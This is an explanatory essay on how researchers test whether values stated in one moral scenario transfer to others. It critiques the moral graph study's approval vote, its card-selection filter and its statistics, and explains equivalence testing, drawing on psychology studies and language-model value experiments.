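# Do values stated in one moral situation hold in others? How the question is tested

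## What it means for a stated value to carry over

Psychologists, philosophers and AI developers often find out what people value by describing a situation and asking what should count in it. They then apply the answers to situations they didn't ask about. This assumes that a value stated in one moral situation holds in others. Researchers can test this assumption in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

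Suppose a young Christian woman tells a chatbot that she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. Researchers ask a member of the public how the chatbot should reply, and the person says it should help her reach her own decision and push no agenda. A parent then asks the chatbot how to make a ten-year-old son behave, because he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Does the value stated for the woman's case also apply to the parent's? In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should answer messages like these, and one criterion from their interviews is close to the remark about helping the woman reach her own decision.

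A lot depends on what the person meant. If they meant that whoever asks for advice should decide, the chatbot sets out the parent's options, including punishments, and leaves the choice to the parent. If they meant that whoever has to live with a decision should make it, the boy has a say too, and helping the parent make him behave begins to look like pushing an agenda. The abortion conversation alone can't show which one the person meant, because the woman who asks is also the one who will live with the outcome.

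A scenario is a single described situation that a person or model has to judge. A context is a morally relevant aspect that several scenarios can share, such as advising someone in distress. Transfer is the degree to which a value, weight or pattern of verdicts found in one set of scenarios holds in another.

### What people can report

A verdict is a judgment on a case, such as that a chatbot should not tell a user to keep her pregnancy. A stated value is something the person judging says should count in reaching that verdict. A ranking puts several stated values in order, such as the user's own decision above her elders' guidance. The weight of a feature is how much a fact about the case, such as the user's age, changes the verdict. Researchers usually infer weights from many verdicts because few people could report them.

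None of these can substitute for another. Two people may agree that the chatbot should not steer the woman, one because the decision is hers and the other because a chatbot knows too little to steer anybody, and they may well disagree about the homework. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, builds its choices from a deep value, a shallow preference and a context, kept separate to show whether a model generalises the value or the preference. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most work on training AI systems rarely deals explicitly with this difference between values and preferences, which makes it easy to mistake a result about verdicts for a result about values.

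The same word can also stand for different values. Klingefjord and his co-authors define a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to allow intimacy, but only the second of these is a value. They record each value on a values card, a short statement of what someone attends to when choosing, which a chatbot drafts from an interview and the person approves. "Honesty" then splits into several cards, including one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence and another about speaking from the heart even when it feels risky. If a person praises honesty in two scenarios but means the first in one and the second in the other, the value has not carried over, even though the word is the same.

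### Four kinds of transfer

A value's relevance carries over if the person looks at the homework scenario and agrees that reaching one's own decision should count there too. Theory gives some reason to expect this. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind the most widely used framework of human values, holds that values by definition transcend specific actions and situations, which distinguishes them from norms and attitudes. Some transfer of relevance therefore follows from the definition, since a concern that applied only to advice about abortion would count as an attitude. But the definition does not require a value to be active in every situation. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* separates value traits, the abstract goals a person holds across situations, from value states, the goals active at a given moment because the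 situation makes them relevant.

People also limit where their own values apply. One participant in the 2024 interviews, a Christian opposed to abortion, received a card stating that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card covered believers of every faith, but she accepted it "only with fellow Christians", because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own.

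A value carries over in **weight** if it keeps its rank or influence as well as its relevance. Someone might place nothing above self-determination in the abortion case, yet place the boy's education above it in the homework case while agreeing that it still matters there. Some psychologists think such shifts are normal. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal by Seligman and Katz that people rebuild their priorities when an issue comes up, rather than applying one general ranking to every issue. In one experiment it reviews, participants read about a conflict between protecting the environment and economic gain, and rated the importance of both values as the immediacy of the profit and the harm varied. Both values stayed relevant throughout, but their ratings changed with the scenario, except among participants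 who rated the two as equally important.

A value that keeps its weight should help predict a person's judgments in other situations. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) describe the usual expectation that someone who thinks a lie is wrong because honesty is a moral value will think lying wrong whether the listener is a stranger, a friend or a colleague. But a verdict also depends on what the person believes about the case. Someone who ranks self-determination first in both conversations may still support locking up a ten-year-old's computer, because they think he cannot yet decide such things and want him to be able to one day. A forecast based on the ranking alone, that they would leave the boy to choose, would be wrong even though the ranking had held. Circumstances can matter in the same way for promises. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do not object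 to judging that one promise should be broken and another kept, if keeping the first would cause great harm and keeping the second would not.

**Conduct.** The last question is whether a stated value carries over to what the person does. The parent who said all this to a researcher might still go home and shout. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) measured this kind of gap using money and electric shocks. Participants had £20 and could spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to weaken or stop a painful shock to another volunteer. The money they kept could be multiplied by up to ten, depending on chance. The 26 people who only imagined the situation said they would keep £1.53 on average. The 20 who believed the shocks were real kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some money.

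Different people gave the hypothetical answers and made the real choices, so the experiment compares averages and cannot show which individuals would have broken their word. Part of the gap came from the thin description of the hypothetical situation rather than from hypocrisy. When the same researchers gave people more context in a second study, the answers moved towards the real behaviour. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that hypothetical answers predict real moral behaviour "rather mixed". It adds that many of the studies measured the answers and the behaviour only once each, which leaves a large share of measurement error in both.

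Success at a later stage does not prove success at an earlier one. A parent who leaves the boy alone out of exhaustion does what someone guided by the value of self-determination would do, even though that value did not influence the parent's decision.

### One person or a whole population

Each kind of transfer can hold for a population as a whole but fail for individuals in it. Suppose four people rate, from 1 to 10, how important it is for the chatbot to help someone reach their own decision.

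| | Abortion scenario | Homework scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 5 |
| Bill | 7 | 9 |
| Carol | 5 | 3 |
| David | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

The average is unchanged, but all four people have changed places, and the correlation between the columns (a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how well one set of scores predicts the other) is 0. Anna's rating in the first scenario therefore doesn't help predict her rating in the second. If everyone had instead rated the value two points lower for the homework, at 7, 5, 3 and 1, the average would have dropped to 4 but the correlation would have been 1. Percentages also don't show whether individuals answered consistently. If 40 people in 100 select a value in each of two scenarios, they may be the same 40 people or 40 entirely different ones.

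Real data look somewhat like the first case. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. The average importance of achievement and of conformity stayed flat, but people's order relative to one another on those values was only moderately stable, with correlations between the first and last waves of 0.41 and 0.43. Noise in the answers probably accounts for much of the reshuffling, because the correlations were already down to 0.47 and 0.51 over the first year. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons across scenarios, although this study compared answers over time.

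*Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, distinguishes two kinds of stability at the individual level, using an imaginary person named Jack. If he always values tradition more than Jane does, that is rank-order stability, which concerns his place among other people. Ipsative stability concerns the order among his own values, such as whether he always values tradition more than benevolence. The second can hold without the first, because Jane may come to value tradition more than Jack does even if the order of his own values stays the same.

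Variation between people does not show how any one person varies, a problem known in statistics as non-ergodicity. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* gives the example of smoking: if 20% of a population smokes, it does not follow that each person smokes for 20% of their life. A relationship between variables that appears across people may also not hold within a person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues, in which fear and avoidance always rose together across people, but more fear went with less avoidance within a few individuals.

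Whether population transfer is enough depends on how the stated values will be used. It is enough for a developer who writes one policy for all users, but an assistant that acts on behalf of one person needs individual transfer.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated on something that has not changed, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Every test of transfer needs both reliability and validity, which fail in different ways.

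Poor reliability makes transfer look worse than it is. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. The ratings correlated at 0.66, and on average 14% of the judgments crossed from one side of the scale to the other. If a person's answer about the abortion scenario changes when the same question is repeated a week later, a different answer about homework is weak evidence that the value failed to carry over. Researchers can check reliability by repeating questions or by testing whether different items meant to measure the same value produce consistent responses, as *Value Portrait* (2025) does for language models.

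Poor validity can make transfer look better than it is. A participant who ticks every kindly worded card will tick the same cards next week, whether the topic is abortion, homework or anything else. Her answers are perfectly reliable and seem to transfer perfectly, but they contain almost no information about her values.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the kinds of evidence that would reveal the problem with her score. Content validity requires the test to cover the full scope of what it measures, and two scenarios cover very little of self-determination. Criterion validity requires the score to correlate with something outside the test, such as her verdicts on fresh cases. Convergent and discriminant evidence shows whether the score correlates with related measures and not with unrelated ones; hers would correlate with both. Even a valid score has limits, and *Pluralistic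 Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reading any such benchmark result as alignment to a specified population under specified conditions, never as a timeless measure of human values.

### Why an alignment target needs transfer

An alignment target is the body of values, rules or judgments that developers train an AI system to follow. Klingefjord and colleagues define it more technically as a data structure that one can turn into an objective function, the quantity that training approximately optimises. People disagree about what the target should include. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of choosing the target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what effects actions will have, and from the dynamic problem that the target may change. Whether stated values carry over is mainly an epistemic problem,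 because a developer who has chosen human values as the target still has to use the few answers people gave to work out the many they did not give.

The numbers make the gap plain. The 2024 study used three scenarios, while a deployed chatbot may talk with hundreds of millions of people. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore list generalisability among their six requirements for a target, and point out that AI systems will also meet situations no human being has faced. Their own solution attaches values to contexts. When a new conversation comes in, the system finds a matching context and retrieves the value that participants judged wisest there. If the software files the woman's message and the parent's message under the same context, the value travels from one to the other automatically, whether or not the people who supplied it would agree. A retrieved value also takes precedence over its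 rivals, so the method needs transfer of weight on top of relevance. (Whether a value ought to carry over is another question, since people sometimes have good reason to judge two cases differently.)

Researchers have five main designs for checking, and no single one covers all four kinds of transfer.

| Test design | What people do | Transfer it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval vote | Select as many of the listed values as they think fit a scenario | Relevance; for individuals only if the same people vote in both scenarios |
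| Forced choice | Pick one option, with no abstentions or ties, over many varied scenarios | Weight, which researchers infer from the pattern of choices |
| Repetition | Answer the same question again after days or weeks | None by itself; it sets the noise ceiling, the highest agreement any other test could show |
| Prediction of held-out scenarios | Judge scenarios that researchers kept back while estimating their values | Verdicts, for individuals and for populations |
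| Observed conduct | Act where the consequences are real | Conduct; for individuals only if the same people also stated their values |

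## The moral graph test: voting on values gathered in other scenarios

Klingefjord and colleagues tested transfer by adding an approval vote to Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure that turns interviews with the public into an alignment target. How much the vote can show depends on where its cards came from and how they reached the participants.

### From an interview to a graph

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. The sample was representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT: the Christian woman's question about abortion, the parent's question about homework, or a question about which weapons the rioters used when they stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant finished the whole process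 in 15 minutes.

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Many people begin with a rule or a slogan, so the researchers gave GPT-4 follow-up questions it could ask, such as what good thing the rule is meant to protect or what the person had paid attention to when making a similar choice. If the person couldn't recall a story, GPT-4 could ask about someone they admire. It used the answers to draft a values card with a title, a one-line instruction and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit until satisfied. The list is the most important part of the card. On one titled "Igniting Curiosity", it includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

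Many people describe much the same value, so the software merged duplicate cards as they came in. Before showing participants their new card, it searched the existing collection for similar ones and asked a language model whether any expressed the same value. Two cards counted as the same only if people following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things. When the software found a match, the participant saw the existing card instead and judged how well it represented what they cared about. After the process, 95% said they felt well represented by the merged version.

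To put the values in order, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who used to choose by one value and now choose by another, and each participant judged three of them. In one story, for the context "When motivation is an issue", the narrator used to rely on discipline and routines, felt exhausted, and then discovered during a chat about astronomy that curiosity worked better. Participants answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the narrator had become wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other things that matter, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow, called an edge, from the old value to the new one. Participants agreed about curiosity and discipline, so a chatbot following the graph would talk to the parent about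 the boy's interests before talking about making him behave.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 edges. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, to identify the winning values for each context. With PageRank, if some participants find A wiser than B and others find D wiser than A, A's win over B also raises D's score.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research organisation that ran the study, published the first public account of it, *OpenAI x DFT*, in October 2023. That account reports only 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, two of which were dropped because voters disagreed about the direction. It also describes a stricter rule, which discarded an edge if a substantial minority voted the other way. Neither publication explains why the totals differ. The discrepancy doesn't affect the test of transfer, which used a separate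 vote.

### The vote and what the researchers inferred

In the extra step, participants saw cards from the scenario they had picked mixed with cards from the other two. They selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Someone who had picked the parenting message might see a card from an interview about abortion and have to decide whether to apply it in a reply to the parent.

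Participants selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times those cards appeared, and cards from the other scenarios 38.3% of the time.

Participants were just as likely to select cards from other scenarios as cards from their own. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as evidence that the values generalise, arguing that otherwise participants would have selected only cards from their own scenario.

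The argument does rule out the possibility that no value ever applies outside the scenario it came from, because the second rate would then be close to zero. But few people would have expected that. The realistic alternative to strong transfer is partial transfer, where many values carry over and many don't. This would probably produce a gap between the two rates, perhaps of ten or twenty points. The case for strong transfer therefore rests on the two rates being equal, which is evidence only if participants saw a fair sample of the cards from each source.

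Because this was an approval vote, it can show whether values remain relevant in another scenario, but not whether they keep their relative weight, which the graph also depends on. A participant could approve of both discipline and curiosity for the same parent without deciding which matters more. The study did not test whether the ranking transfers, which would require taking an edge that participants had agreed on in one scenario and putting it to a vote in another.

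The level of the rates is also hard to interpret. Participants saw six cards at a time, so 38% means they ticked slightly more than two on average. Someone who ticks two or three cards regardless of their content would produce the same figure, so a test like this needs control cards for comparison. The vote can still measure how the ticks divided between the two sources.

Each participant also voted in only one scenario, so the result describes the population and can't show whether any individual would apply the same values to both the woman and the parent.

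The researchers also offer as evidence a sample dialogue in which a parent says their child doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. At each turn, GPT-4 retrieved a card by its context, worked out which items on the card's list applied, and wrote a reply. This shows that the retrieval works in a conversation that no participant had been interviewed about. But it is weak evidence of transfer, because one of the three original scenarios was also about a parent and a reluctant child. One of the researchers played the parent, and the paper reports no ratings of the replies by anyone else.

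### How the software chose the cards

Nobody could read 85 cards carefully in a 15-minute session, so the software chose six to show each participant. According to a footnote in the paper, it took the 12 cards with the highest selection rate and the 12 newest, ranked these 24 by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. It measured similarity using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with related meanings lie close together.

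This is a sensible way to find cards that participants will consider relevant, but it creates a serious problem for the comparison. Participants saw a card from another scenario only if it resembled what they had just said in the interview, so the cards that would have looked out of place were the least likely to appear.

The following numbers are invented to show how large the effect could be. Suppose 12 of the 24 cards come from the participant's own scenario and 12 from the others.

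| Invented example | Cards from own scenario | Cards from other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cards available | 12 | 12 |
| Cards that fit the participant's scenario | 8 (67%) | 3 (25%) |
| Cards left after a filter that passes only fitting cards | 8 | 3 |
| Share of the remaining cards that fit | 100% | 100% |

The six cards on the screen all come from the eleven that fit. If participants select 38% of the fitting cards they see, the selection rate is 38% both for values from their own scenario and for values from other scenarios. These equal rates would not show that two thirds of the values from their own scenario apply, compared with only a quarter of those from other scenarios.

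A real filter will not be that accurate. Two texts can lie close together because they share a topic, even if the same person would endorse one and reject the other. Suppose the filter in the same example also lets through a quarter of the cards that don't fit. That leaves 8 fitting cards out of 9 from the participant's own scenario and 3 out of roughly 5 from the others. If participants select 43% of the fitting cards and none of the rest, the rates are about 38% and 25%, a noticeable gap. So the filter can explain the whole result only if it was very accurate or something else was also narrowing the gap.

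The list of "hottest" cards also distorts the test, because it sorts cards by the outcome the test measures. A card that few people wanted would drop off that list and appear only while it was new. The paper doesn't specify whether the software calculated the rate at which people wanted each card separately for each scenario. If it pooled the scenarios, the list would favour cards that people like in all three.

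The paper doesn't report what share of the 24 cards, or of the top six, came from other scenarios. If the two shares were about the same, the filter didn't screen out those cards more than others, and the equal rates would be fairly strong evidence of transfer. If cards from other scenarios rarely reached the top six, the vote covered only a small and favourable selection of them. The paper also doesn't report how many times participants saw cards of each kind, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for either rate.

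### Other ways to get equal rates

A card worded generally enough will fit almost anything. Klingefjord and colleagues describe rules like "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" as vague or vapid. That rule came from an earlier project that collected principles for a chatbot from the public. If it were printed on a card, people would probably select it equally often for abortion, homework and the Capitol riot, and it would easily pass the test of generalisability. The vote therefore can't distinguish a specific value that applies widely from a sentence with hardly any content.

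Some evidence suggests that the interviews made the cards more general. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the chatbot usually finds "a relatable, more universal value that many would agree with" behind a rule or slogan. In one transcript, a participant wanted her card on religious beliefs to cover only fellow Christians, but the chatbot did not add the restriction. It told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", although the institute's stated goal was a single model that would work for people of every ideological group and culture. The transcript ends without a revised card. If a later participant approved that card in another scenario, they approved a broader value than the one she had stated.

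Not every card was so broad, since one was about instilling discipline. Participants also passed over more than 60% of the cards they saw, which is a bit surprising if every card fitted everywhere, though they may have been picking only the best two or three. Selection rates for individual cards would help show whether the cards fitted other scenarios, because narrowly worded cards should lose votes outside their own scenario even if broad ones do not.

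The interviews produced about 485 cards, and merging duplicates left 85, so the average card represents nearly six people, some of whom may have been talking about different scenarios. A value that came up in interviews about both abortion and parenting belongs to both scenarios, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers classified such a card. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants select 45% of the cards that came only from their own scenario and 25% of the cards that came only from others. If half of the cards classified as coming from other scenarios had also come up in the participant's own, the rate for that group would rise to 35%, reducing the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

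These shared cards can reasonably be taken as evidence of transfer, since people thinking about different problems arrived at the same value, but they did not arrive at it independently. The software showed the later participant a card that someone else had already approved and asked that participant only how well it represented them.

Each of the two published rates pools votes from all three scenarios, which can hide a gap that exists within every scenario. Participants chose their own scenario, so the groups were probably unequal in size, and a popular scenario would supply more of the cards. Its voters would then see mostly cards from their own scenario, while voters in a less popular one would see mostly cards from other scenarios. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if voters in the popular scenario are also harder to please. It leaves out the third scenario for simplicity.

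| Voters | Own-scenario cards shown | Selected | Other-scenario cards shown | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion scenario | 400 | 34% | 100 | 22% |
| Parenting scenario | 100 | 54% | 400 | 42% |
| Both together | 500 | 38% | 500 | 38% |

Each group prefers cards from its own scenario by 12 points, but the combined rates are identical. This would require the groups to differ in both how generously they voted and the mix of cards they saw, and there is no evidence that they did. Separate rates for the three scenarios would settle the question.

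The three messages cover different topics, but all are from a user to ChatGPT, two asking for advice and one for facts. Every participant was thinking about how a chatbot should treat its user, and some values, such as being clear and leaving the user room to think, come with that role whatever the topic. Equal rates across the three messages would be evidence that values transfer between topics within one kind of conversation. They would be much weaker evidence about an AI system that negotiates a contract or manages somebody's money, where there may be no user asking for help and other people's interests matter more.

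The pooled figure also combines similar and dissimilar scenarios. The woman and the parent both face a difficult decision about family life, while the person asking about weapons does not. Values would probably carry over more easily between the first two conversations than from either of them to the third. If the rates were equal for the weapons question too, that would be stronger evidence that values hold across situations than the average is.

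The same language model interviewed everyone, and it may have influenced what they said. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) asked 200 American adults to discuss real dilemmas with language models and measured their values at three points in the session. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. This happened with all three language-model set-ups, but the shift had receded by the next task. A comparison group read considerations written by an AI but had no conversation with it, so the study estimates the effect of the conversation as a whole.

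In the moral graph study, participants voted in the same session as their interview, after the chatbot had finished their card. If GPT-4 nudged everybody in a similar direction, the cards from different scenarios would resemble each other more than the participants' own values did, and the voters would be more inclined to approve them. It is unclear how much this mattered, because *Deflecting the Value Compass* studied conversations about what to do in a dilemma, whereas GPT-4's task in the interviews was to ask questions. Repeating the vote with cards written by people, or by a different model, would be a useful check.

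Each of these explanations could produce equal or nearly equal rates when transfer is only partial, though none of them shows that the values failed to transfer. The filter seems to me the most serious, because we know it operated on every set of cards, while the effects of merging and pooling depend on unpublished numbers.

### Can values be contextual and still carry over?

This result seems to conflict with another claim in the same paper. Klingefjord and colleagues write that values are "highly contextual", and give this as a reason against averaging them or putting them to a simple popular vote. They argue that people who become parents or doctors develop special values that are more than a general rule applied to a new field. If so, the parenting interviews should have produced some values that suit parents especially well, and participants who picked the parenting message should have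 favoured those values. The rates were equal, so there is no sign of such a preference.

The best reply is that one context can cover several scenarios. "When advising someone in distress" could describe both the woman considering an abortion and the parent overwhelmed by arguments over Ritalin. In a talk about the study, Klingefjord and colleagues say the substance of a card is its list of things to attend to, and describe the title and summary as "not super important". On this view, a card with a detailed list is specific but can still apply to many scenarios.

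The paper's claims are also more modest than the equal rates might suggest. It treats generalisability and the other five criteria as matters of degree, and its authors expect that someone could always design a better process. They don't need every value to apply everywhere, and they accept that some new situations may be too unusual for any existing value to help.

This reply removes the contradiction, but it also means the vote grouped the cards in the wrong way. If contexts determine where a value applies, the vote should compare cards whose context matches the participant's scenario with cards whose context does not. Participants should select the matching cards more often, whichever scenario those cards came from. If they selected both kinds equally often, the contexts attached to the edges would have little effect on which values participants chose, and it would be hard to justify using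 them to decide which value a chatbot retrieves.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the vote or a reanalysis of its data. In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute announced that it wanted to build a larger graph from 100 scenarios, with participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting them and running the models would cost $50,000. A graph of that size would allow a much better test, because some pairs of scenarios would be similar and others very different.

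The projects that followed relied on synthetic material, generated by language models. A project page from the Meaning Alignment Institute lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as work in progress. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised a dataset, a trained model and an academic paper, but his final report on the grant contains no results. The institute did release a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, which it describes as trained on a synthetic set of conversations involving values. A synthetic graph may be useful for training, but it can't show whether people would apply their values to a new scenario.

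The team has since taken up a broader programme on aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them, which *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter lists posts up to February 2026, and none of their titles announces a second moral graph built from people's votes.

Researchers could run a new test with the existing 85 cards. They could show each participant a random selection, with no filter for similarity, ask them to vote in two scenarios, and report the results for each card and each pair of scenarios. Random selection would remove the problem with the filter, and the repeated votes would show for the first time whether individuals apply the same values in both scenarios.

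## How to read a selection rate

A selection rate is the number of times people selected an item divided by the number of times they saw it. Its meaning depends on what choices people had. When participants may tick as many cards as they like, a rate of 38% means that most people who saw a card did not select it. When they have to pick one card out of six, 38% is more than twice the rate expected if everyone picked at random.

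The moral graph study used an approval vote, and its two rates were 38.2% and 38.3%. To interpret them, a reader has to know what 38% means in an approval vote and how much to conclude from their being almost equal.

### The same option alone and among rivals

The effect of the format is easiest to see when the same respondent answers in several formats. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues tested language models this way in *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 1,079 everyday dilemmas, each with six possible actions. Each action represented one of the six concerns that moral foundations theory, from psychology, uses to explain moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (or purity) and liberty. In one dilemma, a manager at a small software company discovers a flaw that could expose users' personal data. The care option is to inform the users at once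 and help them. The fairness option is to publish a full report and plan compensation. The sanctity option is to halt all other projects and cleanse the software.

The models judged each action alone, then chose between two, among three, and among all six. The table gives GPT-4o's results for sanctity. The figures for two and three options are simple averages over all the combinations that included sanctity.

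| Options on offer | GPT-4o chose the sanctity option | Rate if it chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| One (accept or refuse) | 83% | 50% |
| Two | 44% | 50% |
| Three | 30% | 33% |
| Six | 7% | 17% |

An action can be acceptable nearly always and still hardly ever be the best option. The totals therefore don't establish that the models' moral preferences are inconsistent, although Jotautaitė and colleagues treat results like these as evidence that they are. For example, halting other work to repair the software is a sensible reaction to a security flaw, so a model has little reason to refuse it when it is the only option, but informing the users is more urgent. A model would contradict itself if, in the same dilemma, it refused one action when it stood alone, accepted another, and then picked the refused action over the accepted one. The published figures can't show how often that happened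 because they are totals over all the dilemmas.

The format can also reverse a ranking. When each action stood alone, GPT-4o accepted sanctity 83% of the time and fairness 68%. When it had to choose one of six, it picked fairness 33% of the time and sanctity 7%. Sanctity ranks second of the six concerns by approval but fifth by forced choice. Approval rates measure which concerns GPT-4o tolerates, while forced choices measure which ones it favors when they conflict.

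Approval rates are also hard to interpret because some respondents say yes to almost anything. GPT-4 accepted the sanctity action 91% of the time and Claude 3 accepted it 37% of the time. Most of this 54-point gap comes from a general readiness to accept rather than a disagreement about purity. Averaged over all six concerns, GPT-4 accepted 84% of the actions and Claude 3 accepted 39%, and when choosing among all six actions, both models picked sanctity 7% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but the problem comes from the question format. People who tick cards on a screen probably also differ in how readily they accept, and an approval rate combines this readiness with how well the card fits.

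In a forced choice, everyone picks exactly one option, so the selection rate doesn't depend on how readily respondents tick options. But the rate only measures how an option compares with the others shown. The chance rate is one divided by the number of options. The rates for all the options add up to 100%, so an option can lose votes merely because another became more appealing. If two options express nearly the same value, they will split the votes for it, and each rate will understate its support. The 7% for sanctity doesn't show whether GPT-4o would rate the sanctity actions as bad or merely rate others as better.

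The chance rate also assumes that a model always picks one action. Claude 2 failed to pick a single action in 24% of the dilemmas, so its six rates add up to 76%. A badly written option will also lose regardless of the value it represents. Jotautaitė and colleagues count 1,068 dilemmas that represent care but only 803 that represent sanctity, which may explain part of sanctity's low score.

### Control cards

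An approval rate depends on both how well the cards fit the scenario and how readily the respondent ticks cards in general. The simplest way to separate the two is to add control cards, some that clearly fit the scenario and some that clearly don't.

Suppose participants select the clearly fitting controls 70% of the time and the clearly unfitting ones 10% of the time. An ordinary card gets 38% on average. If each ordinary card behaves like one kind of control or the other, the share of ordinary cards that fit, f, has to satisfy

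70f + 10(1 − f) = 38

which gives f = 28/60, or about 47%. In general,

share that fit = (rate − unfitting control) ÷ (fitting control − unfitting control)

Now suppose the unfitting controls get 37% and the fitting ones 40%. The formula gives a third, but this result is unreliable because the controls are only three points apart. A sampling error of one point in the 38% would move the answer by 33 percentage points, compared with less than two in the earlier case. Participants who select plainly unfitting cards 37% of the time are also not paying much attention to fit.

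This matters even more when comparing two rates. The difference between the control cards' rates is roughly the largest gap the vote could show. If that difference is 60 points, a failure of transfer could produce a large gap, so equal rates are informative. If it is three points, cards from a participant's own scenario and cards from elsewhere will get nearly equal rates even if no value carries over. Klingefjord and colleagues report no control cards, so their equal rates could fit either case.

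A good control card describes an admirable value that is irrelevant to the question. For participants who picked the question about the weapons of January 6, it could be sitting patiently with someone who is grieving. A card about choosing ripe fruit would be so out of place next to a question about abortion that it would only show whether participants were paying attention. The controls should match the other cards in length and tone. A separate panel should agree in advance on which cards fit each question, because otherwise the researchers' own opinion of where a value applies becomes the standard for everyone else.

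The number of controls on each screen should also stay constant. Some participants may tick two or three cards regardless of how many fit. For them, an approval vote works partly like a forced choice, and each card that doesn't fit makes the others more likely to be ticked.

### When no difference appears

Even with controls in place, comparing the two rates requires the right statistical test. The usual significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the results would be surprising if that were true. If they wouldn't be, researchers report no significant difference. But a small or noisy study often misses real differences, so this result doesn't show that the rates are equal.

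Environmental economists ran into this problem decades ago with benefit transfer. They survey people about how much they would pay for, say, cleaner water in one lake, and governments apply the figure to another lake because a new survey would take too much time and money. To check the practice, researchers survey people at both places and compare the results. For years they counted a transfer as valid if the usual test found no significant difference between them.

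Kristofersson and Navrud (2005), in *Validity Tests of Benefit Transfer*, argued that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Economic theory predicts that a lake's value depends on incomes, prices, the lake's condition and what other lakes people can visit, so it makes sense to start by assuming that two places differ. In their example, the original estimate is $100 per household per year and the transferred estimate is $110. The test's outcome depends on the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the difference.

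| Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | Usual test | 90% interval | Equivalence test with a $20 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2.2 to $17.8 | Significant difference, so the transfer fails | $3.4 to $16.6 | The transfer passes |
| $8 | −$5.7 to $25.7 | No significant difference, so the transfer passes | −$3.2 to $23.2 | The transfer fails |

The difference is $10 in both rows. Under the usual test, the transfer becomes valid when the survey gets worse.

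The equivalence test in the last column reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin, Δ, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other, and try to refute this with two one-sided tests. With an observed difference D and a standard error SE, the test requires both

(D + Δ) ÷ SE ≥ t  and  (D − Δ) ÷ SE ≤ −t

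where t is about 1.645 in a large sample if the researchers accept a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the two values equivalent. An easier way to get the same result is to calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests uses 5%, one at each end.

Two estimates can be both significantly different and equivalent. In the first row, they differ, but by less than the $20 margin.

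Kristofersson and Navrud also applied the test to a published study of Dutch meadowland by Brouwer and Spaninks. The average values were 54.5 and 74.2, a difference of 27%, but one of the samples had only 56 people. The usual test found no significant difference, and Brouwer and Spaninks called the transfer statistically valid. Kristofersson and Navrud allowed a margin of 50%, which they chose because it was absurdly generous, and the transfer still failed. It failed because the standard error of the difference is about 12.7, so the upper end of the 90% interval is almost 41, more than half of 74.2.

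The same test works for the moral graph vote, if one supplies the numbers that the paper leaves out. Assume that all 500 participants voted on six cards each. That makes 3,000 card showings. Assume also that half of the cards came from the participant's own scenario, and that each showing is independent of the rest. The standard error of the difference between two rates near 38% is then

√(0.38 × 0.62 × (1/1,500 + 1/1,500)) ≈ 0.0177

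or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 3.5 points, and the 90% margin is about 2.9. The observed difference is 0.1 points, so the 90% interval runs from about −2.8 to 3.0. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, the vote passes.

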